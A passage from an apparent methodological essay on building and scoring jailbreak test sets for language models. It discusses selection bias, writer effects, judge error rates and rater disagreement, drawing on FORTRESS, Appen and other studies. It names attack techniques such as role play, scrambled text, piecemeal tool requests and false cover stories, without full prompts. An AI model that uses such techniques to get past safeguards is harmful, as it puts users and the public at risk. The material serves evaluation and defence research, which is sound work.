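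Appen's interface sent each prompt to all four models at once, labelled Model 1 to Model 4, and cleared the conversation before the next prompt. If a model refused, the writer could revise the prompt and resend it, and Ford and colleagues grouped and tracked these revisions. Revising produces better attacks, but it also makes the prompt set depend on the models being tested. Writers revise mostly in response to whichever model refuses most, so the revisions work mainly against that model. This probably narrowed the differences between the four models, though harmful response rates still ranged from about 62% for the weakest to 11% for the strongest. If two models were only a few points apart, allowing revisions could determine which one ranked higher. Testers who allow revisions can guard against this by keeping the first version of every prompt and scoring both the first and revised versions.

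### Many writers or a few specialists

Scale AI's writers contributed an average of 100 prompts each, and Appen's contributed an average of 14 scenarios each. If one writer on Scale AI's smaller team favored courtroom settings, a tenth of its prompts might take place in a courtroom. A writer with the same habit on Appen's team would have affected about 4% of its scenarios.

This is an argument for many writers, but skilled attacks take time. *FORTRESS*, the Scale AI set on national security and public safety, notes that finding a single weakness can take hours. The Stanford textbook contrasts 50 people working for one hour with five people working for ten. Many of the 50 might finish without an attack that works on a strong model.

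The two options also differ in cost, even though both involve 50 hours of writing. At $30 an hour, roughly what the *FORTRESS* writers earned, the writing costs $1,500. Suppose that interviewing and training take five paid hours per person. Preparation then takes 250 hours for fifty people and 25 hours for five. The five specialists could each write for 55 hours instead of ten in the 300 total hours that the large group uses.

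Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a set made entirely of expert attacks may have no easy or moderately hard prompts, in which case weaker models all fail nearly everything and can't be told apart. A ranking that runs from small open-weight models to the best closed ones needs prompts across the whole range of difficulty, so it makes sense to have a broad group write most of the set and to pay specialists for the hardest cells. Recording who wrote each prompt takes almost no effort and lets the tester leave out one writer's prompts at a time to see whether the ranking changes.

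### Sets written by experts

The *FORTRESS* writers worked between 24 March and 18 April 2025. Each was assigned one of three risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; political violence and terrorism; or criminal and financial activity. The researchers tied these areas to US and international law, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. They left out offensive hacking because they found it hard to set an objective threshold for harm there.

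For each prompt, a writer tried techniques on leading models until one worked, then wrote a single message based on what they had learned. The instructions recommended patience, unconventional approaches and working backwards from the harmful output they wanted. The writer also produced a list of yes-or-no questions for judging the response and a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, a request to re-enact a famous robbery with modern technology is paired with a request for only the history of the robbery. The writer recorded the risk area, the technique and the model they had used. Another expert then checked that the prompt tested a model's safeguards against a relevant risk.

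The finished set has 1,010 prompts, 500 of them public. The public half covers some topics thinly, with 65 prompts on explosives but only nine on illegal weapons. OpenAI's o3 did extremely well on illegal weapons, but that result is less impressive because it comes from so few prompts.

The *FORTRESS* team's expertise was mainly in red-teaming. Its members included a medical doctor with a background in chemistry, someone with advanced knowledge of explosives, and people with degrees in criminal justice, political science, classical philology, Italian and creative writing. *FORTRESS* lists the lack of deep subject knowledge as a limitation. This limitation probably matters most for weapons. A chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis can ask about that step in plain technical language, while a literature graduate is more likely to ask for the whole recipe under an elaborate pretext, which models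 have had plenty of training to refuse. A set like this may therefore underestimate the danger from knowledgeable attackers. Pay is part of the problem, because $28 to $31 an hour is unlikely to attract a practising virologist.

It is easier to hire people who know a place and its language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes a bilingual prompt set that Scale AI made with the Korea AI Safety Institute. In-house red-teamers wrote 496 new pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Native Korean speakers with degrees in fields such as law, science and linguistics then adapted these pairs and 739 from the original set, 1,235 in all. If a prompt mentioned American institutions or places, the adapter translated the prompt, replaced them with comparable Korean ones and translated the result back into English as a check. If an attack relied on scrambled text, the adapter unscrambled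 it, translated it and scrambled it again. Reviewers used a checklist to check the Korean references, whether the language sounded natural and whether the prompt still asked for the same thing.

The project banned AI tools for writing prompts. Lee and colleagues say the aim was to keep the material human-authored, but the ban also has a statistical benefit. A prompt drafted with help from a model in the comparison may favor or disadvantage that model without anyone knowing.

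Even after careful adaptation, models generally gave less harmful responses to the Korean versions of the prompts. When Lee and colleagues removed the attack techniques and sent plain requests, the difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. They suggest that part of the original difference arose because the red-teamers had refined the attacks in English, and the attacks lost some of their effect in translation. Attacks refined on one model can likewise lose some of their effect on another, even when both are tested in English.

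### Looking after writers and handling what they produce

People who write and test these prompts have to imagine crimes in detail and read the responses. In Appen's project, 17 people made 47,408 ratings of responses, about 2,800 each, and found some degree of harm in a third of them. Lee and colleagues had contributors opt in to sensitive content and gave them access to wellness resources.

An opt-in only protects people who can decline without losing work, so the project needs other tasks to offer them. If only two of ten writers agree to write prompts about child abuse, every prompt in that category will reflect those two writers' habits. The planner should therefore find out which categories each writer is willing to work on before fixing the quotas. Moving writers between categories keeps anyone from spending a month on the worst material and prevents any category from depending on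 a single writer.

Responses need more protection than prompts because a response to a successful prompt may contain the harmful instructions that the prompt only asks for. Appen kept the harmful responses in secure research environments and did not publish them. The *FORTRESS* researchers used only unclassified information and gave their findings and data to the developers before release. They then published half of the prompts because they judged that the benefit to defensive research outweighed the risk of misuse.

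Scale AI was more cautious with its earlier set. It shared its figures on which techniques worked against which models only with the developers, since they would have helped attackers choose where to start. This seems sensible, but outsiders can't see how much of the set is role play, so they can't check whether a model ranked low because it is generally weak or because it has one weakness that the set tests repeatedly. Publishing the number of prompts per technique, as Appen did, without the success rate for each model would reveal much less to attackers.

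### Removing duplicates and reviewing prompts

Ten people who work from the same list of techniques will write some of the same prompts. Exact copies are easy to find, but deciding whether two prompts are near copies takes judgement. For example, two writers might ask the library chatbot to play the inspector reminiscing after the arrest, with one setting the scene in a pub and the other on a train. If one prompt works, the other probably will too, so keeping both counts the same weakness twice.

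If several writers independently came up with the same idea, attackers probably will too, so deleting duplicate prompts loses information about how a model fares against common attacks. One solution is to keep one version, record how many people submitted it, and calculate the score with and without weighting prompts by that number.

Independent review catches problems the writer misses. After three hours on a prompt, a writer may no longer notice that the final wording asks for information found in any encyclopaedia. Ideally, the reviewer should read the prompt before any response to it, because a lurid response can make a harmless request look harmful.

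The *FORTRESS* team also reviewed the questions used to judge responses. People answered them for sample responses, and the researchers compared these answers with those of a panel of AI judges. They rewrote ambiguous questions, repeated the comparison and discarded the 60 lists of questions with the lowest agreement. This removed a lot of vagueness, but it may also have removed some good prompts whose responses are hard to judge, such as half-useful advice. If so, the remaining prompts are easier to judge than the ones attackers will write.

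### The bias from keeping what worked

Keeping only the prompts that succeeded biases the set toward the weaknesses of the model they were tested on. It is still the most tempting way to select prompts, because success seems to prove that a prompt is good and a set full of failures looks like a waste of money.

Suppose that red-teamers write 1,000 prompts. Models A, B and C are equally weak, and each fails on 200 of the prompts. For any two of the models, 80 prompts work on both, including 40 that work on all three.

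| Prompts kept | Number | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Those that worked on A | 200 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Those that worked on A or B | 320 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

If the tester keeps the 200 prompts that worked on A, then A scores 100% and B scores 40%, although they are equally safe. The comparison between B and C is still fair, because neither was used to select the prompts. If the tester selects with both A and B, those two score equally again, but C looks much safer than either. If C came out a year later, a reader would mistake that difference for a year of progress in safety.

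The scores also no longer work as probabilities. All three models give in to 20% of what the red-teamers wrote, but the rates in the last row range from 37.5% to 62.5%. *FORTRESS* reports an example of this effect, an average risk score of 89 out of 100 for a hypothetical attacker who could pick the weakest of 26 models for each prompt. The writers had kept experimenting until an attack got through, so nearly every prompt had already worked on some model.

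A tester who keeps only the prompts that a judge marks as successful also keeps any that the judge marked wrongly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts produce harmful responses, and that the judge flags all 100 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. The tester keeps 145 prompts, and 45 of them, almost a third, did not produce a harmful response.

### Evidence of the bias

Researchers found this problem in ordinary language tests before it became an issue for jailbreaks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models to remove the easy questions from four existing tests, then scored all the models on what was left. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

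The ranking of the models changed depending on which one had filtered the questions. Models built on the same base as the filtering model did especially badly. Some of these changes may have been noise, because the scores were so close that a few questions could change a model's rank. Human annotators also disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining questions, so the ranking depended heavily on the most disputable answers. Phang and colleagues also looked at two sets that people had written by trying to fool a model, which is closer to red-teaming. These sets also seemed to lower the targeted model's score the most, though two sets are too few for a firm conclusion.

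Many testers now filter with a panel of models, which spreads the bias across the panel but does not remove it. MLCommons, for instance, kept base requests that drew an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models. If exactly one of the other 11 models has answered a request unsafely, an unsafe answer from the twelfth keeps the request in the test and counts against that model, whereas a safe answer removes the request and earns the model no credit. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves more generally that when a test keeps questions few panel members can solve, a model's own vote can never raise its score on the remaining questions, provided that the tester scores the same responses that were used in the vote.

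In a coding test, Li found that the penalty persisted when the models answered the same tasks in another prompt format. When half of the panel came from one model family, models from that family that were not on the panel were also at a modest disadvantage. The effect may differ in size for jailbreaks, since these tests measured ability, but voting selects prompts in the same way.

The bias is reversed if testers keep prompts that models refused. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, includes only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused. This is a reasonable way to ensure the questions are harmful, but it could make those five families look safer than they are. The researchers therefore planned to compare a model used in the filtering with others in its family, and the five families with three models from other families.

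Such comparisons can reveal a large bias but not a small one, because models also differ in how safe they are. The *FORTRESS* team made a similar check with five open-weight models that the prompt writers had not used. These models' risk scores ranged from 23 to 78, broadly in line with the other models, and the team concluded that bias was minimal. With a spread that wide, the check could not detect a penalty of five or ten points on the models the writers did use.

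### Reducing the bias and what it costs

Writing without a target, as Scale AI's team mostly did, avoids the problem, but most prompts fail. The eight models in its ranking gave seriously harmful responses to between 8 and 67 of the 1,000 prompts, and people still had to read all the other responses. Writers also improve more slowly without feedback.

The writers can get feedback from models outside the comparison, which was the purpose of the 212 practice prompts. This works only if the practice models are unrelated to the ones in the comparison and have decent safeguards. Such models are hard to find when the ranking should include every important developer. The remaining models also tend to be weaker, so the writers may stop refining a prompt before it would work on the best models.

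If the writers have to practise on the models under test, they can divide their effort evenly. The *FORTRESS* team rotated between developers, with 19.4% of the testing on OpenAI's models, 19.4% on Anthropic's, 21.0% on Google's, 19.8% on Meta's and 20.4% on others. The researchers acknowledge that adversarial selection is "generally unfair in comparisons" and call the rotation a best effort. Rotation takes little more than some organisation, but it is fair only among the models that take part, as the example with Model C shows. Equal time also doesn't guarantee equal pressure, since a writer may need ten attempts to get past one model and two to get past another.

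Rotation is more useful with a log of which model each prompt was tried on. Suppose that model A gives in to 50% of the prompts written against it and 40% of those written against model B, while B gives in to 40% of the prompts written against it and 30% of those written against A. Each model does ten points worse on the prompts that target it. A looks 20 points worse than B if only the prompts written against A are used, but the two tie if only those written against B are used. With equal numbers of each, the gap is ten points, the same as the gap between their scores on prompts aimed at the other model. *FORTRESS* reports a breakdown of this kind, showing how each developer's models did on prompts that the writers had tried on each of the other developers' models.

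A tester comparing a model from OpenAI with one from Anthropic can also use the log to drop every prompt that the writers tried on either company's models. If the 500 public prompts follow the shares above, about 306 would remain. This makes the comparison fairer but less precise, and each pair of developers needs a different subset, so the method is better for checking a close result than for ranking models.

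An easier step is to discard the responses used for selection and collect new ones. A model's responses to the same prompt vary, so some prompts worked the first time by luck. If all 1,000 prompts had the same 20% chance of working on A, the 200 that worked would be no different from the rest, and only about 20% of them would work again. If certain prompts always worked on A and the others never did, all the selected prompts would work again. Real models fall between these extremes, so new responses remove the effect of luck but not the bias that comes from A's particular weaknesses. This takes one more response and one more judgement per prompt for each model used in the selection.

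The selector can also choose prompts blind, using written criteria such as whether the prompt fits its cell, asks for something clearly harmful and differs from the others. A blind selector will keep many prompts that fail against every model. Some testers won't be able to afford this, especially if people judge the responses, and will want to select for difficulty anyway. They can still compare models if they measure difficulty on a separate panel of models from the ones they rank, but they can't claim to know how often attacks succeed in general.

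The way prompts are selected can greatly affect the level of a score. For the grammar test *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, checked one another's work and selected the sentences that were hardest for current models. The best model reached a correlation of 0.36 with the right answers, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Selecting hard sentences leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but the low score doesn't show that models are nearly guessing about the grammar of ordinary sentences. The same caution applies to an ASR of 60% on prompts that red-teamers chose because they work.

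## Judging the responses

Suppose the library chatbot, playing the inspector, says that the murderer "poured my tea every morning that week". It has named nobody, but anyone who has read the first chapter knows that the housekeeper pours the tea. Two judges who both understand the response may still score it differently, one as a success for the attacker and the other as a failure, because they disagree about how much the chatbot has to reveal for the attack to succeed.

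### Written success criteria

A specific enough written record from the tester for each base request can settle most of these disputes in advance. Here the criterion might be a name, or any detail that points to a single character. It should also cover a response that names the wrong character, and one that names the right one after three paragraphs of warnings. In *FORTRESS*, each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions, which the judge answers instead of forming a general impression of the response.

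Cybersecurity needs more elaborate criteria because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A port scanner, which finds open entry points on a network, is as useful to defenders as to attackers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale AI deals with this by scoring the request and the response separately. Graders score the request first, from the prompt alone, so that the response can't affect that score. They then score how much the response helped by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user given an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while a user given working code only has to find a target.

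The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. A working scanner is medium severity if the user wanted to check their own code, and critical if the user named a victim. Graders disregard cover stories such as "I am a penetration tester". They also score the conversation as a whole, so a response that completes a tool the attacker collected in three harmless-looking pieces still counts as providing the tool.

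In September 2026 Scale AI ran 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts against six models. The worst, an open-weight model, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. These percentages come from a simpler test than the two-part scoring, in which a language model marked a response as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. They therefore don't distinguish medium findings from critical ones, and two models with the same rate could differ a good deal in how much damage their responses would do.

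### Human panels and how far they agree

People are the obvious judges, and a panel is safer than one person. In Appen's 2025 study by Ford and colleagues, about 16 people rated each response on a scale from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). The raters didn't know which model had written a response, and the researchers excluded raters' scores for responses to their own prompts.

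The tester still has to turn the ratings into a score for each attack. If two of 12 raters call a response mildly harmful, the attack succeeds under an "any rater" rule and fails under a majority rule. If the tester averages the ratings, it counts as one-sixth of a success. The "any rater" rule also makes a model look worse as the panel grows, because each extra rater is another chance for a response to be flagged.

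Researchers often report agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement they would expect if the same ratings were spread over the responses at random:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Ford and colleagues found an alpha of 0.80 overall, with 0.82 for GPT-4o's responses but only 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Alpha also depends on how many responses the raters flag, so the lower figure needn't mean that they found Claude much harder to judge. For example, if two raters disagree on six responses out of 100 and each flags 50, alpha is 0.88, because chance alone would produce about 50 disagreements. If each flags only five, chance would produce fewer than ten disagreements, and alpha drops to 0.37.

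Safe models therefore tend to have low alphas, but I don't think these are just an artefact of the arithmetic. In the second case, the raters flagged eight different responses between them and agreed on two. The model's score depends entirely on those eight, so the tester needs to know that the raters disagreed about most of them, which the 94% overall agreement would hide. High agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, because raters who misread the criteria in the same way will agree with one another.

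### Model judges and tiered review

Running Scale AI's 1,849 prompts on six models produces 11,094 responses. At two minutes each, one person would need about 370 hours to read them, and a panel of three who each read every response would need about 1,110 hours in total. Most testers therefore use a language model as judge, at least for a first pass.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges with human labels on two collections of responses. Five of the six ran on the same underlying model, so the differences between those five came from their instructions and procedures. JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, performed best. On the first collection, it agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 responses and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks. StrongREJECT's judge, which also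 scores separate qualities of the response, came second. JADES's creators also assembled the first collection, which may have favored it, but it led on the second as well.

Accuracy can mislead, as in the second collection, where people had labelled 73 of the 330 responses as successes. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, classified 85.5% of the responses correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would have been correct on 78%. Only 64.7% of the responses that JailbreakBench's judge flagged were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes.

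In tiered review, a model judge screens every response, people check those it flags or marks as uncertain, and specialists decide the worst cases. This reserves people's time for the cases that matter most, but it only removes false alarms. If the judge misses 10% of one model's harmful responses and 30% of another's, nobody will find out unless people also read some of the responses it passed.

### How judge errors change a score

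Let *a* be the true attack success rate. The judge catches a share of the true successes, called the true positive rate (TPR), and these add TPR × *a* to the score. It also wrongly flags a share of the failures, called the false positive rate (FPR). Failures make up 1 − *a* of the responses, so the false alarms add FPR × (1 − *a*). With one response per prompt, the expected score is

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

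Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still give them quite different scores. In their example, half of the attacks on each model succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet one model scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Solving for the judge's error rates gives the following counts for 200 responses from each model.

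| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 100 | 100 |
| Successes the judge catches | 76 | 90 |
| Failures the judge wrongly flags | 16 | 30 |
| Correct verdicts | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Measured ASR | 92/200 (46%) | 120/200 (60%) |

The judge makes 40 mistakes on each model. On Model A they are mostly missed successes, which lower the score, while on Model B they are mostly false alarms, which raise it.

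If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both models, the expected gap between their scores would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The gap would look smaller than it is, but the expected scores would stay in the right order as long as the judge flags successes more often than failures.

False alarms matter most for strong models. If a model has a true ASR of 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, then out of 10,000 responses, 100 are successes, and the judge catches 90. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 failures. The measured ASR is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and 69% of the flagged responses are false alarms. With an FPR of 5.8%, which JADES had on Mu's first collection, the measured ASR would be 6.6%.

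The formula also implies that the expected score can't be lower than the FPR, as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR. Scale AI's judge must therefore have had an FPR of roughly 1% or less on the two models that scored below 1%, though it could still have missed many of their violations. MLCommons's judge had an FPR of 37.9% when checked against human labels, but by the same reasoning that rate can't apply to the benchmark, where the judge flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests. The responses in the check were presumably much harder to judge than most of those in the benchmark.

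A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the illustration, this correction turns 2.88% back into 1%. But if the tester assumes an FPR of 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate is 0.4%, and telling those two FPRs apart would take thousands of labelled failures. For a strong model, having people read every flagged response is usually easier.

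A judge's error rate is likely to differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges frequently mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and other research in which model judges favoured their own output. They also cite a comparison in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. Error rates can also differ between attack techniques. Attacks that use strings of near-gibberish can make a model produce nonsense, which some judges count as a success.

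### The wording of the judge's instructions

The same model can judge strictly or leniently depending on how the tester phrases its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm in the same way, but they varied in whether they asked for an assessment of each claim in the response or an overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang wrote three paraphrases of each of the four combinations.

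The measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the judge prompt. It ranged from 13.3% to 33.3% even among paraphrases that asked for the same procedure and the same kind of persona. One of these called the judge an expert in AI safety assessment, and another called it a "seasoned content safety specialist". GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 versions.

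The rankings varied less than the rates across the 12 sets of instructions. Zhang measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The mean was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so two sets of instructions typically disagreed about one pair or none. The disagreements were mostly about models in the middle of the ranking. GLM-5 looked worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording, at 7.9% against 5.8%, and better under another, at 15.0% against 16.8%. DeepSeek V3 came last under all 12. Zhang says MiniMax M2's position as the safest model was also stable, but when Zhang resampled the requests, its order relative to GPT-4.1 changed between wordings in 51.5% of the samples.

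Much of the variation came from copyright requests. Their rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 wordings, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. They made up a quarter of the set, so they alone could move the overall rate by about ten points. Whether a close paraphrase of a song is harmful is more a matter of opinion than whether a recipe for a nerve agent is, and the definition of harm as "actionable" information doesn't suit songs very well. Clearer criteria for copyright would probably help more than a better judge.

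Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording of the instructions is right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the six models tested, and its own rate ranged from 4.8% to 21.9% depending on the wording.

### Two readings of the Appen results

Human panels can cause the same kind of problem. After the 2025 study, Appen sent the same 726 prompts to the successors of the four original models, and twelve people rated the English responses. In February 2026 Appen reported an ASR of 0.27 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that both were more vulnerable than their predecessors. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, May 2026) gave English rates of about 0.18 and 0.11 for the same two models, and reported that GPT had improved and Claude was essentially unchanged.

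The table shows both sets of results as percentages.

| Model family | Old model, 17 raters | New model, 12 raters (February) | New model, nine raters (May, English) | New model, May headline (English and Spanish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 19.2% | 26.6% | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| Claude | 10.7% | 19.1% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Pixtral | 62.4% | 54.9% | 50.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen | 38.6% | 33.9% | 31.2% | 33.4% |

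In 2025, Ford and colleagues defined the ASR as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response from any model, but the figures they reported match the share of individual ratings above 1. The later figures are also shares of ratings. GPT-5's 26.6% means that 26.6% of the ratings of its responses indicated at least mild harm, which could come from many raters flagging a few responses or a few raters flagging many.

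The second possibility seems to explain much of the gap between February and May. The May analysis used nine of the 12 English raters, whom Ford and colleagues chose to match nine Mexican Spanish raters in age and gender. If the nine gave the same ratings in both analyses, subtraction shows that the other three flagged about 52% of GPT-5's responses and 43% of Claude's. The nine flagged 18% and 11%, respectively. The raters also agreed with each other more in May, as one would expect with three unusually strict raters left out.

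Ford and colleagues explain why they reduced the panel, but not why the rates fell so far below those published three months earlier. Age and gender are unlikely reasons, since Appen found in February that neither had a significant effect on the ratings. Neither analysis shows which raters were right. The three raters may have misunderstood the scale, or they may have noticed harm that the nine overlooked. To find out, somebody would have to reread the responses on which they differed.

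The comparison between generations also mixes languages. The May headline figures average English and Spanish results for the new models but use only English results for the old ones. On that basis, GPT improved from 19.2% to 14.7%. In English alone, it improved only to 18.1%, which is much weaker evidence of progress. Qwen's improvement is larger when the Spanish results are left out.

The comparison also depends on how harmful a response must be to count as a successful attack. In February, raters called 13.9% of GPT-5's responses mildly harmful, up from 4.0% for GPT-4o. If only ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse count, GPT's attack success rate improves from 15.2% to 12.7% even with all 12 raters, while Claude's still gets worse, from 5.7% to 8.2%. GPT-5 may get more "mildly harmful" ratings because it refuses outright much less often. Raters marked only 0.4% of its responses as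 flat refusals, compared with 62.8% of GPT-4o's. They can more easily see mild harm in a reply that engages with a harmful request and gives safe advice than in "I can't help with that."

The old and new models also had different judges. Appen counted 29 raters in its February analysis, the original 17 plus the second panel's 12, so apparently nobody rated both generations. If the second panel was stricter, every new model would look worse than it should. Appen could have checked this by mixing some of the old models' responses into the set the second panel rated.

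Some of the explanations from February conflict with the tables. Appen attributed Claude's low scores to high refusal rates, but raters marked only 12.9% of the old Claude model's responses and 1.4% of the new one's as flat refusals, far fewer than for GPT-4o. The written summary also lists GPT-4o's success rates as 6.7% with images and 4.3% with text, but the table lists 9% and 30%. Anyone citing results like these should first recalculate them from the rating counts.

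### The reversal in Spanish

For the May study, two native speakers translated the prompts into Mexican Spanish and a third checked the translations. Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, at 50.5%, compared with 31.2% for Qwen Omni. In Spanish, Qwen was more vulnerable than Pixtral, at 35.6% compared with 32.0%. GPT-5 fell from 18.1% in English to 11.2% in Spanish, and Claude hardly changed.

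Ford and colleagues argue that lenient Spanish-speaking raters can't explain this, because general leniency would lower every model's score without changing their order. They suggest that safety training in English makes models respond differently to persuasion in Spanish. They cite as evidence that role play worked less well in Spanish, while harmful images worked better.

The argument rules out uniform leniency, but raters may be more lenient toward some models than others. By the subtraction above, the three English raters whom the May study left out flagged about 52% of GPT-5's responses and 42% of Qwen Omni's, whereas the other nine flagged 18% and 31%. The two groups of English speakers appear to have ranked those models in opposite orders after reading the same responses. Differences between the English and Spanish panels could likewise have contributed to the reversal between Pixtral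 and Qwen. Having bilingual raters score responses in both languages would help separate the effect of language from the effect of the panel. For now, the result is a good reason to test in Spanish before making claims about Spanish-speaking users, but it is weaker evidence about how safety training works.

### Auditing a judge for each model

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model. A tester can do this with a modest amount of human reading:

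1. Fix the criteria, the judge model and the exact wording of its instructions before looking at any scores. Use a separate batch of responses with human labels to choose the wording.
2. Run the judge on every response. For each model, take all the flagged responses, or a random sample if there are too many, and a random sample of the rest.
3. Remove the model names and the judge's verdicts, and mix the responses together. Have two people label each one independently and a third settle disagreements.
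4. Estimate the number of true successes for each model, scaling up any that turn up in the sample of unflagged responses.
5. Check whether the errors cluster in one attack technique, harm category or language.
6. Repeat the comparison with a second wording of the judge's instructions, and report both results if the order of the models changes.

Here is an invented audit of two models with 1,000 responses each.

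| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the judge flags | 30 (3.0%) | 20 (2.0%) |
| True successes among them | 12 | 18 |
| Unflagged responses | 970 | 980 |
| Unflagged responses that people read | 200 | 200 |
| True successes in that sample | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated successes among all unflagged responses | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Corrected ASR | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The audit's estimates reverse the judge's ranking and make Model B look worse than Model A. The estimates for the unflagged responses are uncertain because a single success in A's sample counts as almost five. The flagged responses alone contain 18 true successes for B and 12 for A, which is enough to show that the judge's ranking is unreliable, but not that A is safer.

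The tester should keep the labelled responses. Running the judge on them again when a new model arrives, or when the developer updates the judge, will show whether the judge's standards have shifted. A new human panel can also rate a sample of them alongside the new model's responses, to check whether its standards differ from the earlier raters'.

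## Calculating how many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a tester sends 360 prompts to two models. Thirty-six succeed against Model A and 50 against Model B, so the ASRs are 10% and 13.9%. B did worse on those prompts, but A might have done worse on another 360 of the same kind.

### The prompts in the set and the prompts they stand for

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the specific items in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar items. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because only the estimate of generalized accuracy has sampling error from the choice of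 items.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, each always giving the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test with the same questions would produce the same two-question gap. But if each model would get half of all such questions right, its score on a fresh 100 would typically differ from 50 by about five, so a gap of two is almost no evidence of which model is better.

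Which quantity matters depends on the purpose. A developer who has patched 12 known jailbreaks wants to know whether those 12 still work. The only noise comes from variation in the model's responses, which averaging over repeated runs reduces. Anyone who ranks models is making a claim about the wider population of prompts, so they also have to account for the variation that comes from which prompts were chosen.

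### What an interval means when experts wrote the prompts

The usual calculations assume that the prompts are a random sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Red-teamers, however, write what occurs to them, and nobody has a list of all possible jailbreaks to sample from.

The objection is correct and limits what an interval means, but the interval is still useful. The population can be the prompts that the same writers might equally well have produced under the same brief and selection process. An interval then describes how much the score would vary from one such set to the next. It leaves out variation from other writers, next year's techniques, and differences between paid red-teamers and real attackers, so uncertainty about real attackers is wider than the interval by an amount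 that nobody can calculate from the set.

More prompts from the same process don't reduce that extra uncertainty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that fails only on one kind of prompt, which attackers use constantly and the test almost never includes. No number of clean results from that test would put a limit on the attackers' success rate. To make claims about attackers, a tester needs evidence that the test prompts resemble theirs. Kaur found that prompts within each of two public sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, were far more similar to one another than to 9,089 real user queries. But those queries were mostly ordinary, and no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

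### The interval around one score

Treat each prompt as a draw from the population, with a probability *p* of succeeding against the model. The result is 1 or 0, and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*, so the standard error of the ASR is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The tester doesn't know *p*, so they use the measured ASR instead. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured ASR to 1.96 above it. If the tester repeated the whole process many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the population rate.

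At an ASR of 10%, a set of 363 prompts (the number of scenarios in Appen's set) gives an interval of about ±3.1 points. A set of 1,000 prompts, like Scale AI's, gives ±1.9. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many prompts.

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the interval on simulated data, drawing the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The approximation is much worse for rates near 0%, where strong models' ASRs lie. If the true ASR is 1% and the set has 300 prompts, the simple interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time.

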